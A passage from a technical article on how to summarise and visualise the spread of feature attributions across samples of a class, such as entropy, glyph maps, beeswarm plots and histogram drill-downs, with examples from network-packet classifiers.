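$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_{ij} - \bar{a}_j)^2,$$

and the standard deviation $s_j$ is its square root. The square root returns the spread to the units of the attributions, so the 6 for B means that its samples are typically 6 units of score away from their mean. NIST's *Measures of Scale* divides by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which is usual when estimating the spread of a larger population from a sample. With 100 samples this raises the standard deviation by half a percent.

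Squaring gives distant values a large weight. In C, each of the ten strong attributions is 9 units from the mean and adds 81 to the sum, while each of the 90 zeros adds 1. The ten samples account for 810 of the total 900. NIST treats this sensitivity to extreme values as a weakness and recommends other measures for data with long tails, but it is useful to an analyst trying to find rare strong attributions.

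The interquartile range is the difference between the 75th and 25th percentiles, so it spans the middle half of the data. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the median, so about half the values lie within that distance of the median. In NIST's long-tailed sample, the standard deviation was 998 and the median absolute deviation was 1.16.

Sign agreement is simpler still. It is the share of samples whose attribution has the more common sign.

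| Feature | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Median absolute deviation | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 100% |
| B | 6.0 | 12.0 | 6.0 | 50% |
| C | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 100% of non-zero values |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% |
| E | 4.7 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 62% |

The interquartile range and the median absolute deviation both make C look perfectly consistent. The interquartile range would do so until the strong attributions made up about a quarter of the class, when it would jump to 10, and the median absolute deviation would do so until they made up about half. These measures work well for attributions with a few meaningless outliers, but poorly for detecting small groups.

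Sign agreement is 50% for B, which shows that the feature has no consistent direction. It is also 50% for D, because it doesn't depend on the size of the attributions, so it is only useful alongside the mean absolute value. It also needs a rule for zeros. In C, 10% of the samples have a positive attribution and the rest have zero, so C scores 10% if the zeros count and 100% if they don't.

*InstaSHAP* (2025) instead uses the variance to test whether the model uses a feature at all. A SHAP value of zero in one sample doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature, since a function such as $\cos(2\pi x)$ can be zero at some points without being zero everywhere. If the variance over the whole dataset is greater than zero, the model uses the feature. The test works because SHAP values average to zero over the data used to compute the average prediction, so a variance of zero means that every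 value is zero. It doesn't work within a class. If every attribution of A in the class were 3, the variance would be zero even though A would be consistent evidence for the class.

### Entropy and the Gini coefficient on a common scale

Cherepanov and colleagues tested four measures of spread: the variance, the standard deviation, entropy and the Gini coefficient. To make the results comparable, they first converted the attributions to a range from 0 to 1. In the example, the lowest attribution of any feature is −6 and the highest is 10, so a shared range gives

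$$x_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + 6}{16}.$$

The two values of B become 0 and 0.75, and those of A become 0.55 and 0.575.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25. Since $x^2 \le x$ in this range, the variance cannot exceed $\bar{x} - \bar{x}^2$, which is largest when the mean is 0.5. The variance reaches 0.25, and the standard deviation 0.5, when half the values are 0 and half are 1. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 by multiplying the variance by four and doubling the standard deviation.

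To calculate entropy, an analyst divides the range into $K$ bins of equal width and finds the share $p_b$ of the samples in each bin $b$. The entropy, divided by its maximum, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{b=1}^{K} p_b \log p_b,$$

with empty bins counting as zero. It is 0 if all the samples are in one bin and 1 if every bin has the same number of samples.

The Gini coefficient is best known as a measure of income inequality. It is half the average difference between two samples, divided by the mean:

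$$G = \frac{1}{2n^2\bar{x}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|x_i - x_k|.$$

With the shared range and ten bins, the four measures give these results:

| Feature | Doubled standard deviation | Variance times four | Entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| E | 0.58 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

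B has a higher doubled standard deviation than E, but E has a much higher entropy. Entropy depends on how many bins the samples occupy and how evenly they fill them, but not on how far apart the bins are. B's samples occupy two of the ten bins, so its entropy cannot exceed $\log 2/\log 10$, or 0.30. Its entropy would be the same if those two bins were next to each other.

Cherepanov and colleagues preferred entropy for their network data because its values covered the range from 0 to 1 more evenly. This helps in a display, where most of the squares would otherwise be nearly the same size. The rescaled variance is the square of the doubled standard deviation, so it pushes small values even closer to zero. However, the largest squares don't necessarily mark the most misleading averages. An analyst who investigated features in order of entropy would look at E first and could overlook the clean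 split in B, even though every sample of B is 6 units from the mean and half the samples of E are within about 4 units of theirs.

Entropy is better for finding features whose attributions take many different values. Cherepanov and colleagues recommend letting the user choose among all four measures because each describes a different aspect of the distribution. The standard deviation is the more natural default for checking whether the mean represents the samples, since it is calculated from their distances to the mean.

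Entropy also depends on the number of bins. With ten bins, both values of D fall into the same bin, so D has an entropy of 0. With eight bins, a boundary at zero separates the two values, and D has an entropy of 0.33. This is the same as B's entropy, although B's attributions are 30 times as large. Cherepanov and colleagues don't specify how many bins they used, so their entropy values are hard to compare with anyone else's.

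The Gini coefficient has a different weakness: it depends on where zero is. On the original attributions, C has a coefficient of 0.9 because a tenth of the samples account for the entire total. Scaling turns the zeros into 0.375 and reduces the coefficient to 0.13. For B, the coefficient is undefined on the original scale because the mean in the denominator is 0. Even after scaling, A and D get different coefficients, although their attributions differ by the same 0.4 units.

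### One range for all features or one for each

The results above depend on using the same range for every feature. If each feature has its own range, the lowest attribution in every column becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A's values of 2.8 and 3.2 then become 0 and 1, and its doubled standard deviation rises from 0.03 to 1, the largest possible value. A, B and D all look maximally variable, followed by C at 0.60 and E at 0.58. Entropy doesn't distinguish A, B and D either, since all three get 0.30.

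Scaling each feature separately removes the size of the differences and keeps only the shape of the distribution. A and B have the same shape, with half the samples at each end. This scaling can help find columns with two groups, however far apart the groups are, but it makes the most consistent feature in the example look like the least consistent. Cherepanov and colleagues don't make clear which kind of range they used, and a reader needs to know this before interpreting the spread.

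A shared range has its own problem, because one extreme attribution can determine it. Suppose a sixth feature had an attribution of 90 in a single sample. The shared range would then run from −6 to 90, and B's doubled standard deviation would fall from 0.75 to 0.13. The first five features would keep their order by standard deviation, but their order by entropy would change. E would occupy only two of the ten bins, so its entropy would drop from 1.00 to 0.29, slightly below B's.

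Such differences in range occur in practice. Cherepanov and colleagues published two histograms of individual features, one with a scale reaching about 8 and the other, for packets of the chat program ICQ, about 600. Setting the ends of the range at percentiles, as with the colours of the barley maps, limits the influence of extreme values but also cuts off part of the tail, which may contain the rare strong attributions.

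If the attributions share a meaningful unit, the standard deviation needs no scaling. An analyst can report a standard deviation of 6 units of score for B and 0.2 for A, and these numbers stay the same when someone adds another feature to the display.

### The spread of the samples and the precision of the average

The standard deviation of C is 3. Its standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in the average, is $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$. Both numbers often appear after a "±" sign, and readers easily confuse them.

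Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, explains the difference between the two measures with the blood sugar of 36 people, which has a mean of 106 and a standard deviation of 30 milligrams per decilitre. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 95% of people lie within two standard deviations of the mean, between 46 and 166. The standard error is $30/\sqrt{36} = 5$, and two standard errors on either side of the mean give a 95% confidence interval from 96 to 116. This interval shows where the population mean is likely to be, and many people have a blood sugar outside it. Habibzadeh adds that many authors report the standard error to make their data appear less variable.

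For C, the interval within two standard errors of the mean runs from 0.4 to 1.6, and none of the 100 attributions lies inside it. A also has no attributions inside its interval of 2.96 to 3.04, but there the gap is too small to matter.

The interval within two standard deviations of the mean of C runs from −5 to 7. It contains all 90 zeros but none of the strong attributions, and it extends well below zero although no attribution is negative. In a normal distribution, about 95% of values fall within two standard deviations of the mean, but attributions often aren't normally distributed. An analyst can infer from a large standard deviation that the mean describes the samples poorly, but not whether the cause is a split, a long tail or an even spread.

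Both measures can miss a rare effect when the sample is small. If 10% of the instances in a large class have an attribution of 10 and the rest have 0, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of containing only zeros. The estimated mean, standard deviation and standard error will then all be 0, and the feature will seem both irrelevant and precisely measured.

### Average maps without a display of spread

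In 2022, Cherepanov and colleagues published average CAMs of network packets without a measure of spread. They displayed the averages for Vimeo, SCP, Spotify and Gmail, each over 100 packets, as coloured grids and listed the most influential bytes for each of 14 classes. The colours show each byte's mean attribution, so a reader can't tell a byte with a moderate effect in all 100 packets from one with a strong effect in a few of them.

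For Skype, for example, the influential bytes in the list are 11 to 16 of the transport header, identified as the acknowledgement number and neighbouring fields. The class is also listed as containing both TCP and UDP packets. Only TCP has an acknowledgement number. The researchers padded the shorter UDP header with zeros, so these bytes hold only padding in a UDP packet. The model may respond to the acknowledgement number in TCP packets and ignore the padding, in which case the average mixes two groups. It may instead also use the padding to recognise UDP packets, so that these bytes matter in both groups for different reasons. A standard deviation beside each average would show how much the attributions differ, and separate averages for TCP and UDP would help to distinguish the two explanations.

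A sample of 100 packets can also miss rare patterns. If a byte has a strong effect in 1% of the packets, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even a display with a measure of spread would then show nothing unusual.

However, the model had given each of the 100 packets a probability above 90%, so they were not a random sample. Networks usually calculate this probability with the softmax function, which compares the exponentials of the class scores. With only one competing class, a probability above 90% requires a score more than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, higher than the competitor's. The attributions determine the score, so filtering by probability indirectly filters the attributions too.

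To see how this can narrow the spread, suppose that each sample's attributions add up to its class score, that the features other than B contribute a total of 7 to every sample, and that the only competing class always scores 0. Samples in which B is +6 then have a score of 13 and a probability of almost 100%, and those in which it is −6 have a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. The model assigns all of them to the class, but only the first group passes the filter. In that group B has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 0, so it looks like consistent evidence for the class even though it was evidence against it in half the samples.

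The filter can also widen the spread of a feature. If 20 samples pass, including all ten in which C is 10, the standard deviation of C rises from 3 to 5. Its mean rises from 1 to 5, so C looks five times as important as it is in the whole class.

The threshold may have had little effect on the published maps, because the network had an F1 score of 0.98 and many of its packets probably passed the 90% threshold anyway. An analyst with access to the model can check by drawing another 100 packets of the same predicted class without the threshold and comparing both the means and the standard deviations. If they differ, the original maps describe only packets that pass the threshold and should be labeled that way.

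## Showing the summary and its spread in one picture

The average maps of 2022 gave each byte only a colour. A year later, Cherepanov and colleagues added the spread by drawing a square in every cell of the map. The square's colour shows the byte's average attribution, and its size shows how much that attribution varies between packets. Such a square is a glyph, a small mark that represents values by its colour, size or shape.

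### How the glyph map works

To draw the map, a program reduces each feature's column of attributions to two numbers. The analyst chooses a measure of the centre to set the colour and a measure of spread to set the size. For packets, Cherepanov and colleagues found the mean and entropy the most representative. The program then splits the long row of features into shorter rows and stacks them, so a packet of 1,500 bytes fills a grid of 10 by 150 cells. The features keep their original order because a field such as a port number takes up neighbouring bytes, which sorting would separate.

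Each square's colour shows its aggregate, with red for the highest, blue for the lowest and white for the middle of the range. Its area scales with the byte's variability, so a byte with twice the variability of another gets a square with sides about 1.4 times as long. Doubling the sides would quadruple the area and exaggerate the difference. Every square also has a minimum size so that its colour is readable. Hovering over a cell shows its exact values, and clicking on it opens a histogram of the attributions behind it.

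Box plots and violin plots are the usual ways to show a distribution, but Cherepanov and colleagues rejected them because they work only when there are relatively few distributions to show, and a packet requires a hundred or more. They also tried a small bar in each cell. Bars are easy to compare in a single row but less so in a two-dimensional grid, and bars rising from the bottom of each cell made the map look disorderly, while centred squares did not.

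The researchers rejected three colour scales that are popular in machine learning. Jet, the classic rainbow scale, varies unevenly in brightness and is unsuitable for colour-blind readers. Viridis and turbo let readers distinguish more values, but neither draws attention to the middle of the range, where the researchers expected to find features with mixed results.

### White squares

The paper describes white in two ways, as the middle of the range of aggregates and as a balance between positive and negative attributions. These agree only if the range is symmetric around zero. In the made-up class, features A to E have means of 3, 0, 1, 0 and 2. On a scale from −3 to 3, B and D are white and the rest are shades of red. On a scale from 0 to 3, white falls at 1.5, so B and D turn deep blue and C turns pale blue, although C never counts against the class. Anyone who draws such a map should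 fix white at zero and print the scale.

Blue also has a different meaning in each paper. Cherepanov and colleagues used it for bytes with no relevance in the single-packet maps of 2022, but in the glyph map it marks the lowest aggregates, which can be evidence against the class.

Even with white at zero, the colour doesn't distinguish B, whose attributions of +6 and −6 cancel, from D, whose attributions are all tiny. *A General Approach to Visualizing Uncertainty in Statistical Graphics* (2025) describes the same problem with shades of grey, where a value known to be exactly in the middle looks identical to an even mixture of lighter and darker values. In the glyph map, only the size of the square distinguishes the two features.

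### Which way the size scale runs

The 2023 paper is ambiguous about what a large square means. According to the abstract, the size "describes the variability", which most readers would take to mean that a larger square means more variability. In the usage scenario, however, "smaller squares indicate a strong variability". The figures do not resolve this, because their captions link size to variability without giving a direction.

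Other passages support both readings. The scenario's analyst begins with large red cells to confirm what she already knows about packets, and later picks a cell with a smaller square when she is looking for a hidden split. Both steps make sense if large squares mark consistent cells. But the researchers also suggest reusing the glyph for correlations, with a larger square for a stronger correlation, which would be inconsistent with using larger squares for less spread. The scenario is the only place that states a direction outright, so it is the safer guide to the published maps.

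The choice greatly affects B. The table shows what share of its cell each square would cover, using the spreads calculated earlier on a shared range and a minimum of 10%. White represents zero.

| Feature | Colour | Standard deviation, large = variable | Standard deviation, small = variable | Entropy, large = variable | Entropy, small = variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, consistent | deep red | 10% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
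| B, split | white | 75% | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| C, rare but strong | pale red | 38% | 62% | 14% | 86% |
| D, irrelevant | white | 10% | 97% | 10% | 100% |
| E, evenly spaced | medium red | 58% | 42% | 100% | 10% |

If large squares mark variable features and the analyst uses the standard deviation, B has the largest square of the five. If the scale is reversed, B has the smallest square and no colour, so it is the least conspicuous mark on the map. Reversing the scale with entropy is arguably worse, because B's square then covers 70% of its cell and D's covers all of it, and in a grid of hundreds of cells B would look like another irrelevant byte.

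The minimum size also does more harm on a reversed scale, because it makes the squares below it look alike, and those squares belong to the most variable features. On the unreversed scale they belong to the most consistent features, where small differences hardly matter.

One argument for the reversed scale is that people notice large coloured areas first, and it seems sensible that what they notice should be true of most packets. This scale suits an analyst who wants to confirm that a model relies on the expected bytes. An analyst who wants to know where the average misleads needs large squares to show high variability instead. On either scale, white squares on a white page are invisible unless they have an outline or the cells have a grey background.

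### Packets and Wi-Fi signals

Cherepanov and colleagues tried the glyph map on a network with six convolutional layers that sorts packets by application. The classes ranged from about 5,000 packets for the chat program AIM to almost 7.9 million for the file-transfer protocol FTPS, so they cut the larger classes to roughly 5,000. The network reached an F1 score of 92.8% on test data. They compared the maps of four classes and left out the encrypted part of the packets, which was irrelevant in all four.

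The port numbers stood out, as did the protocol number and header checksum. In one map the first bytes of the payload were also red, which suggests that the model recognises the application's own header there. In the scenario, such matches with expert knowledge are grounds for more trust. That is reasonable for the protocol number, since some applications use UDP and others TCP.

The checksum is more suspect. Routers calculate it from the whole IP header, including the addresses. The researchers replaced the addresses with zeros so that the model could not rely on them, but unless they also recalculated the checksum, it still carried traces of the originals. A red square shows where the model's evidence was but not what it was, so two classes can have identical maps even if the model uses different port numbers to identify each.

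The maps were much harder to read for UJIIndoorLoc, a collection of Wi-Fi signal strengths used to locate phones inside buildings. The three classes that Cherepanov and colleagues show can be told apart, but each has many influential features scattered across the grid with no visible structure. They suspect that several features have more than one mode and that the averages mix these modes. Splitting the class by one of these features might help, but with so many candidates an analyst has little basis for choosing, and they concede that the resulting split may not be the best. They also suggest sorting features by attribution where the data permit it, which seems more promising for Wi-Fi transmitters than for bytes, because the order of bytes has a meaning.

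This evidence shows what the map can display, but not how well people read it, because the analyst in the scenario is fictional and the researchers left testing with network experts for later. *Model-Aware Visual Analytics for Aligning Data Shift in Network Traffic Classification* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) reports a qualitative evaluation of a dashboard that includes class-level summaries. The evaluation covers the whole dashboard, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of any one display.

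### One dot for every sample

A beeswarm plot shows every value in a column, whereas the glyph map reduces the column to two numbers. Each feature has a row, each sample is a dot in that row, and the dot's horizontal position is its SHAP value. Where many samples have similar SHAP values, the dots pile up and the row gets thicker. The dot's colour shows the sample's value for that feature, from low to high.

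Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, drew such a plot for a heart disease model with 11 features and 1,189 patients. In the row for sex, the dots form two clusters, one for men and one for women. Older patients generally get higher attributions for age, but the amount varies between patients, which suggests that age interacts with other features. Attributions for resting ECG and fasting blood sugar are close to zero for everyone.

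In such a plot, B would have one cluster at −6 and another at +6. If the colours show only low values on the left and only high values on the right, the feature's own value explains the split. If both clusters mix colours, the effect probably depends on another feature. The glyph map has no equivalent of this colouring. The colours are less useful for port numbers, where "high" and "low" mean nothing.

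Position also conveys numbers better than colour. *Rethinking the Ranks of Visual Channels* (2021) describes how people judge the ratio between two values most precisely when they compare positions, less precisely with lengths, and less precisely still with the brightness of heatmap cells.

Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against beeswarm plots when a clinically important subgroup has very few patients, because the majority's dots can obscure it. They do not test this advice. How serious the problem is depends on where the subgroup's dots lie. The ten strong attributions of C would be easy to see, because they sit alone at 10 while the other 90 dots are at 0. But suppose that 20 of 10,000 patients have a rare condition and all get an attribution of +2, in a row where the other patients range from −3 to +3. Readers could not pick out those 20 dots, even though the feature affects all 20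 patients in the same way. An analyst who knows which patients they are can plot them separately, but would see no reason to do so from the original plot.

The other limit is space. With rows 5 millimetres high, a beeswarm plot of 1,500 bytes would be 7.5 metres tall.

### Bars, boxes and violins

A bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values has as many rows but shows far less. B would have the longest bar, followed by E, A, C and D, but the chart wouldn't show that B's direction changes or that C matters in only ten samples.

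A box plot draws a box from the 25th to the 75th percentile with a line at the median. B's box would run from −6 to +6 with the line at 0, wrongly suggesting that most samples lie somewhere in the middle, where there are none. E's box would run from −2 to +6, so the two features would look similar. C's box would collapse to a line at 0. Most programs would add its ten strong attributions as outliers, but all ten have the same value and would appear as a single point.

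A violin plot replaces the box with a smoothed density curve and its mirror image. It would show B with two bulges, C with a large bulge at 0 and a small one at 10, and E as a long shape of fairly even width. Too much smoothing merges the bulges, a weakness the violin plot shares with the global mode. It is still a better choice than a box plot for attributions, because the analyst needs to see when the values split into groups.

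### Ranks and subgroups

Hinns and Martens summarised their photographs with critical difference diagrams. Each segment has a mark on a horizontal axis at its average rank, and a thick bar joins segments whose ranks do not differ significantly. They placed the bars by comparing every pair of segments across the same images with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Twelve segments make 66 pairs, and a few of these could appear to differ significantly by chance, so they applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many comparisons.

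The bars show how uncertain the ranking is and shrink as images are added, but they can easily be mistaken for a measure of spread. Suppose the eyes rank above the mane in 55% of photographs and below it in the rest, by similar margins. A bar would probably join the two segments with 100 photographs but would disappear with 10,000, even though the mane would still rank higher in 45% of them. The diagram also discards signs, so a feature like B, with a strong attribution in every image, would rank near the top every time whatever its sign and look like the most dependable of all.

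Some displays show the groups within a class directly. *Tribe or Not?* (Ahn, Yan and colleagues, 2021) presents TribalGram, a tool for comparing groups of people without overgeneralising about them. The paper's example uses 3,100 tweets about guns by liberals and conservatives, scored on seven attributes such as care and authority. Each attribute has a vertical axis, and a clustering program divides the tweets into subgroups, which appear on the axis as rectangles. A rectangle's vertical position shows the subgroup's typical value, its height the variance, its width the number of tweets, and its colour the probability of belonging to one side or the other.

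TribalGram plots the attributes of tweets, but the same glyph would work for attributions. B could appear as two flat rectangles of equal width at +6 and −6, and C as a wide rectangle at 0 and a narrow one at 10. This is the most informative picture of these two features if the clustering program finds the right groups. But the program uses all the attributes together, so it might divide the class along some other feature, and B would then appear as two tall rectangles centred near 0.

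Ahn and colleagues considered ten existing designs before choosing parallel axes, which use space less efficiently than the alternatives but let a reader follow a trend across attributes. They judged that such trends are hard to see in layouts with one glyph per sample.

### Two maps, or two values in one colour

For hundreds of features, the simplest alternative to the glyph map is a pair of maps, one coloured by mean and the other by standard deviation. The slides for the University of Washington's *CSE442 Uncertainty* lecture call this arrangement "juxtaposition" and use "superposition" for merging both maps into one. With a pair of maps, a small or white square can't hide a feature. B, for example, would be white in the first map but the darkest cell in the second. However, the reader has to find the same cell in both maps, which is tedious in a grid of 1,500 unless the program highlights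 it in each.

A single map can also show both values in colour, for example with hue for the mean and saturation for the spread, but the number of colours grows quickly. *A Data- and Task- Oriented Design Framework for Bivariate Communication of Uncertainty* (2021) warns that in one common scheme of this kind, readers must memorise the legend once there are more than nine classes.

*Value-Suppressing Uncertainty Palettes* (Correll, Moritz and Heer, 2018) reduces the number of colours by using fewer of them where the data are less reliable. A palette might have eight colours for values with low uncertainty, four for the next level, then two, and a single grey for the most uncertain values. That makes 15 colours, compared with 32 if every level had eight. *Reframing Spatial Uncertainty Visualisation with a Layered Grammar of Graphics* (2026) draws the legend as a fan, with the finest distinctions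 along the outer edge and fewer towards the centre. In a crowdsourced test, Correll and colleagues found that people gave more weight to uncertainty in their decisions with these palettes than with ordinary two-variable maps.

The idea works badly for spread between samples. If an analyst divides the doubled standard deviation into four equal levels, B, at 0.75, reaches the top level and turns grey. This distinguishes it from D, which stays white. But grey suggests that the value is too uncertain to report, and nothing about B is uncertain. It moves the score by 6 units in every sample, yet the palette would lead the reader to ignore it. *Colour Blinded by the Noise* (Mason, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) makes the related criticism that these palettes can't handle values that jump between two distant outcomes.

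The palettes also depend heavily on scaling. *The Noisy Work of Uncertainty Visualisation Research* (2024) maps the same data twice, changing only the range, and a trend visible in one map practically vanishes in the other. The review concludes that the palettes are unsuitable for exploring data. Similarly, adding the earlier example's sixth feature, with its single attribution of 90, to the five features here would move B to the lowest level and turn it from grey to white.

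Mason and colleagues also studied the pixel map, which is more useful here. It divides each region of a map into small pieces and colours each piece by one value drawn from that region's distribution. In their test with 137 people, how visible a pattern was matched its statistical significance more closely in pixel maps than in value-suppressing maps. Showing the standard deviation through colour saturation made no significant difference compared with leaving it out.

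That test was about hiding patterns that could be due to chance, not showing how samples differ, but the design also suits attributions. An analyst with 100 samples could divide each cell into 100 pieces, one per sample, and sort them by value. B's cell would be half red and half blue, D's almost white all over, and C's white with a red strip covering a tenth of it. At 100 pixels per cell, 1,500 bytes would take 150,000 pixels, a fraction of an ordinary screen. Cells that small may be hard to make out without zooming in, and nobody seems to have tried the design on class-level summaries.

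### Choosing a display

The capacities in this table are rough estimates for one page or screen.

| Display | B, split | C, rare but strong | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar chart | longest bar | short bar | dozens |
| Beeswarm plot | two clusters | cluster at 0, ten dots at 10 | dozens |
| Box plot | one wide box | line at 0, one outlying point | dozens |
| Violin plot | two bulges | large bulge at 0, small one at 10 | dozens |
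| Critical difference diagram | high average rank | low average rank | about a dozen |
| Subgroup glyphs | two rectangles, if the clusters are right | wide rectangle at 0, narrow one at 10, if the clusters are right | about a dozen |
| Glyph map, large = variable | large white square | medium pale red square | hundreds |
| Paired maps | white cell and dark cell | pale cell and medium cell | hundreds |
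| Value-suppressing palette | grey cell | pale red cell | hundreds |
| Pixel map | half red, half blue | one-tenth red | hundreds |

Apart from the untried pixel map, the displays that hold hundreds of features reduce each distribution to one or two numbers, so they can flag B but can't show that it is split. An analyst with 1,500 bytes can use a glyph map or paired maps to pick the 20 features with the largest standard deviations, and then draw a beeswarm or violin plot of those 20. The shortlist should also include the features with the largest single attributions, because a byte with an attribution of 10 in one packet out of 100 and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of only about 1 and would probably be left out otherwise.

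## Drilling down from the summary to the raw samples

To find out why a feature such as B varies so much between samples, the analyst has to drill down interactively from the summary to a subset of the samples behind it, and then to single samples.

Cherepanov and colleagues designed their 2023 interface around a rule by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman: "Overview first, zoom and filter, details on demand." The map of the whole class is the overview, a selected range of attributions is the filter, and a single packet is the detail. This order saves a lot of work. A class of 5,000 packets with 1,500 bytes each has 7.5 million attributions, which the map reduces to 1,500 squares, and the analyst investigates only a few of those. But the overview determines where the analyst looks. If B resembles an irrelevant byte on the map, the analyst has no reason to click on it, so opening a few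 packets at random is also worthwhile.

### The histogram filter

The interface works as a loop:

1. The program computes the map from all samples of a class.
2. The analyst clicks on a cell, and the program draws a histogram of that feature's attributions.
3. The analyst selects a range of the histogram, such as one of its peaks.
4. The program recomputes the map from the samples inside that range.
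5. The analyst picks a cell in the new map and returns to step 2, or stops. The loop ends at the latest when only one sample remains.

Step 4 produces a subgroup map, a summary of only some of the class's samples. If $S$ is the current set of samples and the analyst selects the range from $l$ to $u$ for feature $j$, the new set is

$$S' = \{\, i \in S : l \le a_{ij} \le u \,\}.$$

The program then recalculates the average and spread of every feature over $S'$. Each filter applies on top of the earlier ones, so the set can only shrink.

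Suppose that in the made-up class of 100 samples, all ten samples in which C is 10 are among the 50 in which B is +6. The loop then gives these maps:

| Samples in the map | Number | Mean of B | Standard deviation of B | Mean of C | Standard deviation of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole class | 100 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B between 5 and 7 | 50 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B between −7 and −5 | 50 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
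| B between 5 and 7, C between 9 and 11 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The analyst clicks on B, sees one bar at −6 and another at +6 with nothing between them, and selects the bar at +6. In the new map, B turns from white to deep red and the mean of C doubles. In the map of the other half, B is deep blue and C has no influence. The analyst then clicks on C in the first subgroup's map to separate the ten samples with strong attributions from the 40 with zero, and ten samples are few enough to open one by one.

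Cherepanov and colleagues illustrate the filter with a byte in ICQ packets. An expert looks at the byte's histogram and removes some of the packets to get a map of the rest. The paper doesn't say what the removed packets contained, but it mentions that attributions can split when only some packets of a class have certain header information. This may apply to ICQ, because the researchers' 2022 list of important bytes records both TCP and UDP for it. The histogram contains only attributions, so the analyst has to read the packets to check this explanation.

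### From a byte's position to its content

A CAM marks only positions, so the tool that Cherepanov and colleagues built in 2022 shows the packet's content next to the CAM. It starts with a list of packets, with each one's predicted class, the model's probability for that class, addresses, port, protocol and payload size. Selecting a packet opens three more views: a tree of its header fields, its CAM, and its bytes as plain text and in hexadecimal.

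The views are linked, so when the analyst selects a byte in the CAM, the program highlights the same byte in the text and hexadecimal views. Selecting the IP address in the tree highlights the four bytes that encode it. An early version did not link the CAM to the tree, an omission that came up when network experts tried the tool.

The researchers' results for Spotify show why the content matters. In the average map, the important bytes included the TCP sequence number. This is a standard header field, but its value doesn't characterise an application, because it counts the bytes sent over a connection from a starting point that is different for each connection. Packets from the same connection often have similar sequence numbers, so a network trained on a few long connections could learn to recognise those connections instead of Spotify. In *Interpretable Network Traffic Classification by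 Integrating Human Expertise with Machine Learning*, a talk about the group's work, Cherepanov lists the sequence number as a misleading feature. An analyst can check whether the packets with the highest attributions come from a handful of connections by reading their sequence numbers.

The analyst needs packets from both groups to explain a split such as B's. If all 50 packets with a positive attribution use TCP and all 50 others use UDP, the transport protocol is a plausible cause. One packet from each group would not be enough, since any two packets differ in many bytes. Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the model responds to the protocol byte, because TCP and UDP headers differ in other ways. The analyst can test whether it does by changing only that byte and running the packet through the model again.

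The raw packet also differs from what the model received. An analyst might notice that all the packets in a subgroup share an IP address, but the model could not have read that address directly, because the researchers had replaced it with zeros. The tool greys out the Ethernet header in the CAM to show that the model didn't receive it, and it would help to mark the addresses the same way.

The 2022 tool links a single packet to its content, and the 2023 interface links a class to its subsets. The researchers planned to combine the two tools. They also proposed a search for packets in which the same bytes contributed to the class, so that an analyst could start from one suspicious packet and see how common its pattern is.

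### Starting from a change in the data

A drill-down can also start with a change in the traffic. Cherepanov and colleagues built their 2026 system to investigate data shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, an update to a chat program may change its packets so much that the classifier no longer recognises them. The researchers compared several methods for detecting packets unlike the training data and built the most effective one into a dashboard.

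The dashboard lets the analyst move from changes in the whole distribution down to individual packets. It shows the distribution of the detector's scores, two-dimensional projections of the packets, summaries of each class and explanations of single packets. The analyst can compare the new packets of a class with the ones the model was trained on, a natural comparison that the histogram filter lacks. In a qualitative evaluation, the system helped practitioners detect shifts, relate them to their knowledge of networks and plan corrections.

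In *Data Drift Detection in Network Data*, a master's thesis from the same group, Feil (2025) also developed a dashboard that lets experts detect, analyse and manage such changes. Experts may need training to use such a dashboard. Cherepanov reports that domain experts find data drift hard to interpret, and that combining it with labelling and explanations makes the task more complex.

These tools are specific to network packets. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) presents three more general programs. Zennit computes attributions for neural networks, CoRelAy runs analyses over the attributions of a whole dataset, and ViRelAy is a web application for browsing the data, attributions and analysis results together. An analyst can use ViRelAy to check a group that a clustering program has found, whereas with the histogram filter the analyst has to pick the cell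 and the range.

### What the filter guarantees

After the analyst selects the samples in which B is +6, B has a standard deviation of 0 only because the filter removed every sample with a different value. Filtering also reduces the variation of a feature that has no groups, such as E. If the analyst selects the samples in the highest quarter of E's attributions, E's mean rises from 2 to 8 and its standard deviation falls from 4.7 to 1.2. E then looks like strong and consistent evidence for the class in the subgroup map, although the cutoff was arbitrary.

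New evidence can therefore come only from the raw samples and from cells that the analyst didn't filter on, and even some of those cells are not independent of the filter. In the network used for the 2023 maps, each CAM value can depend on 25 neighbouring bytes, so two values fewer than 25 positions apart share some of those bytes. If the squares next to B also turn red, they may only reflect the same evidence as B.

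Grouping the samples by predicted class can also create misleading links between distant cells. Suppose that features B and Z are independent and each equally likely to add +6 or −6 to a sample's total, that the other features add 1, and that the model assigns a sample to the class if the total is above 0. Samples with both features at −6 total −11 and are left out of the class. Among the samples in the class, Z is therefore always +6 when B is −6, but only half the time when B is +6.

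The model adds up the same two features for every sample, but a pair of subgroup maps would suggest that it has two strategies and uses Z when B counts against the class. The link between B and Z disappears if the analyst includes the samples that the model assigned to other classes. The program can compute CAMs for these samples in the usual way, using the output weights of this class instead of those of the predicted class.

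### Chance differences among 1,500 cells

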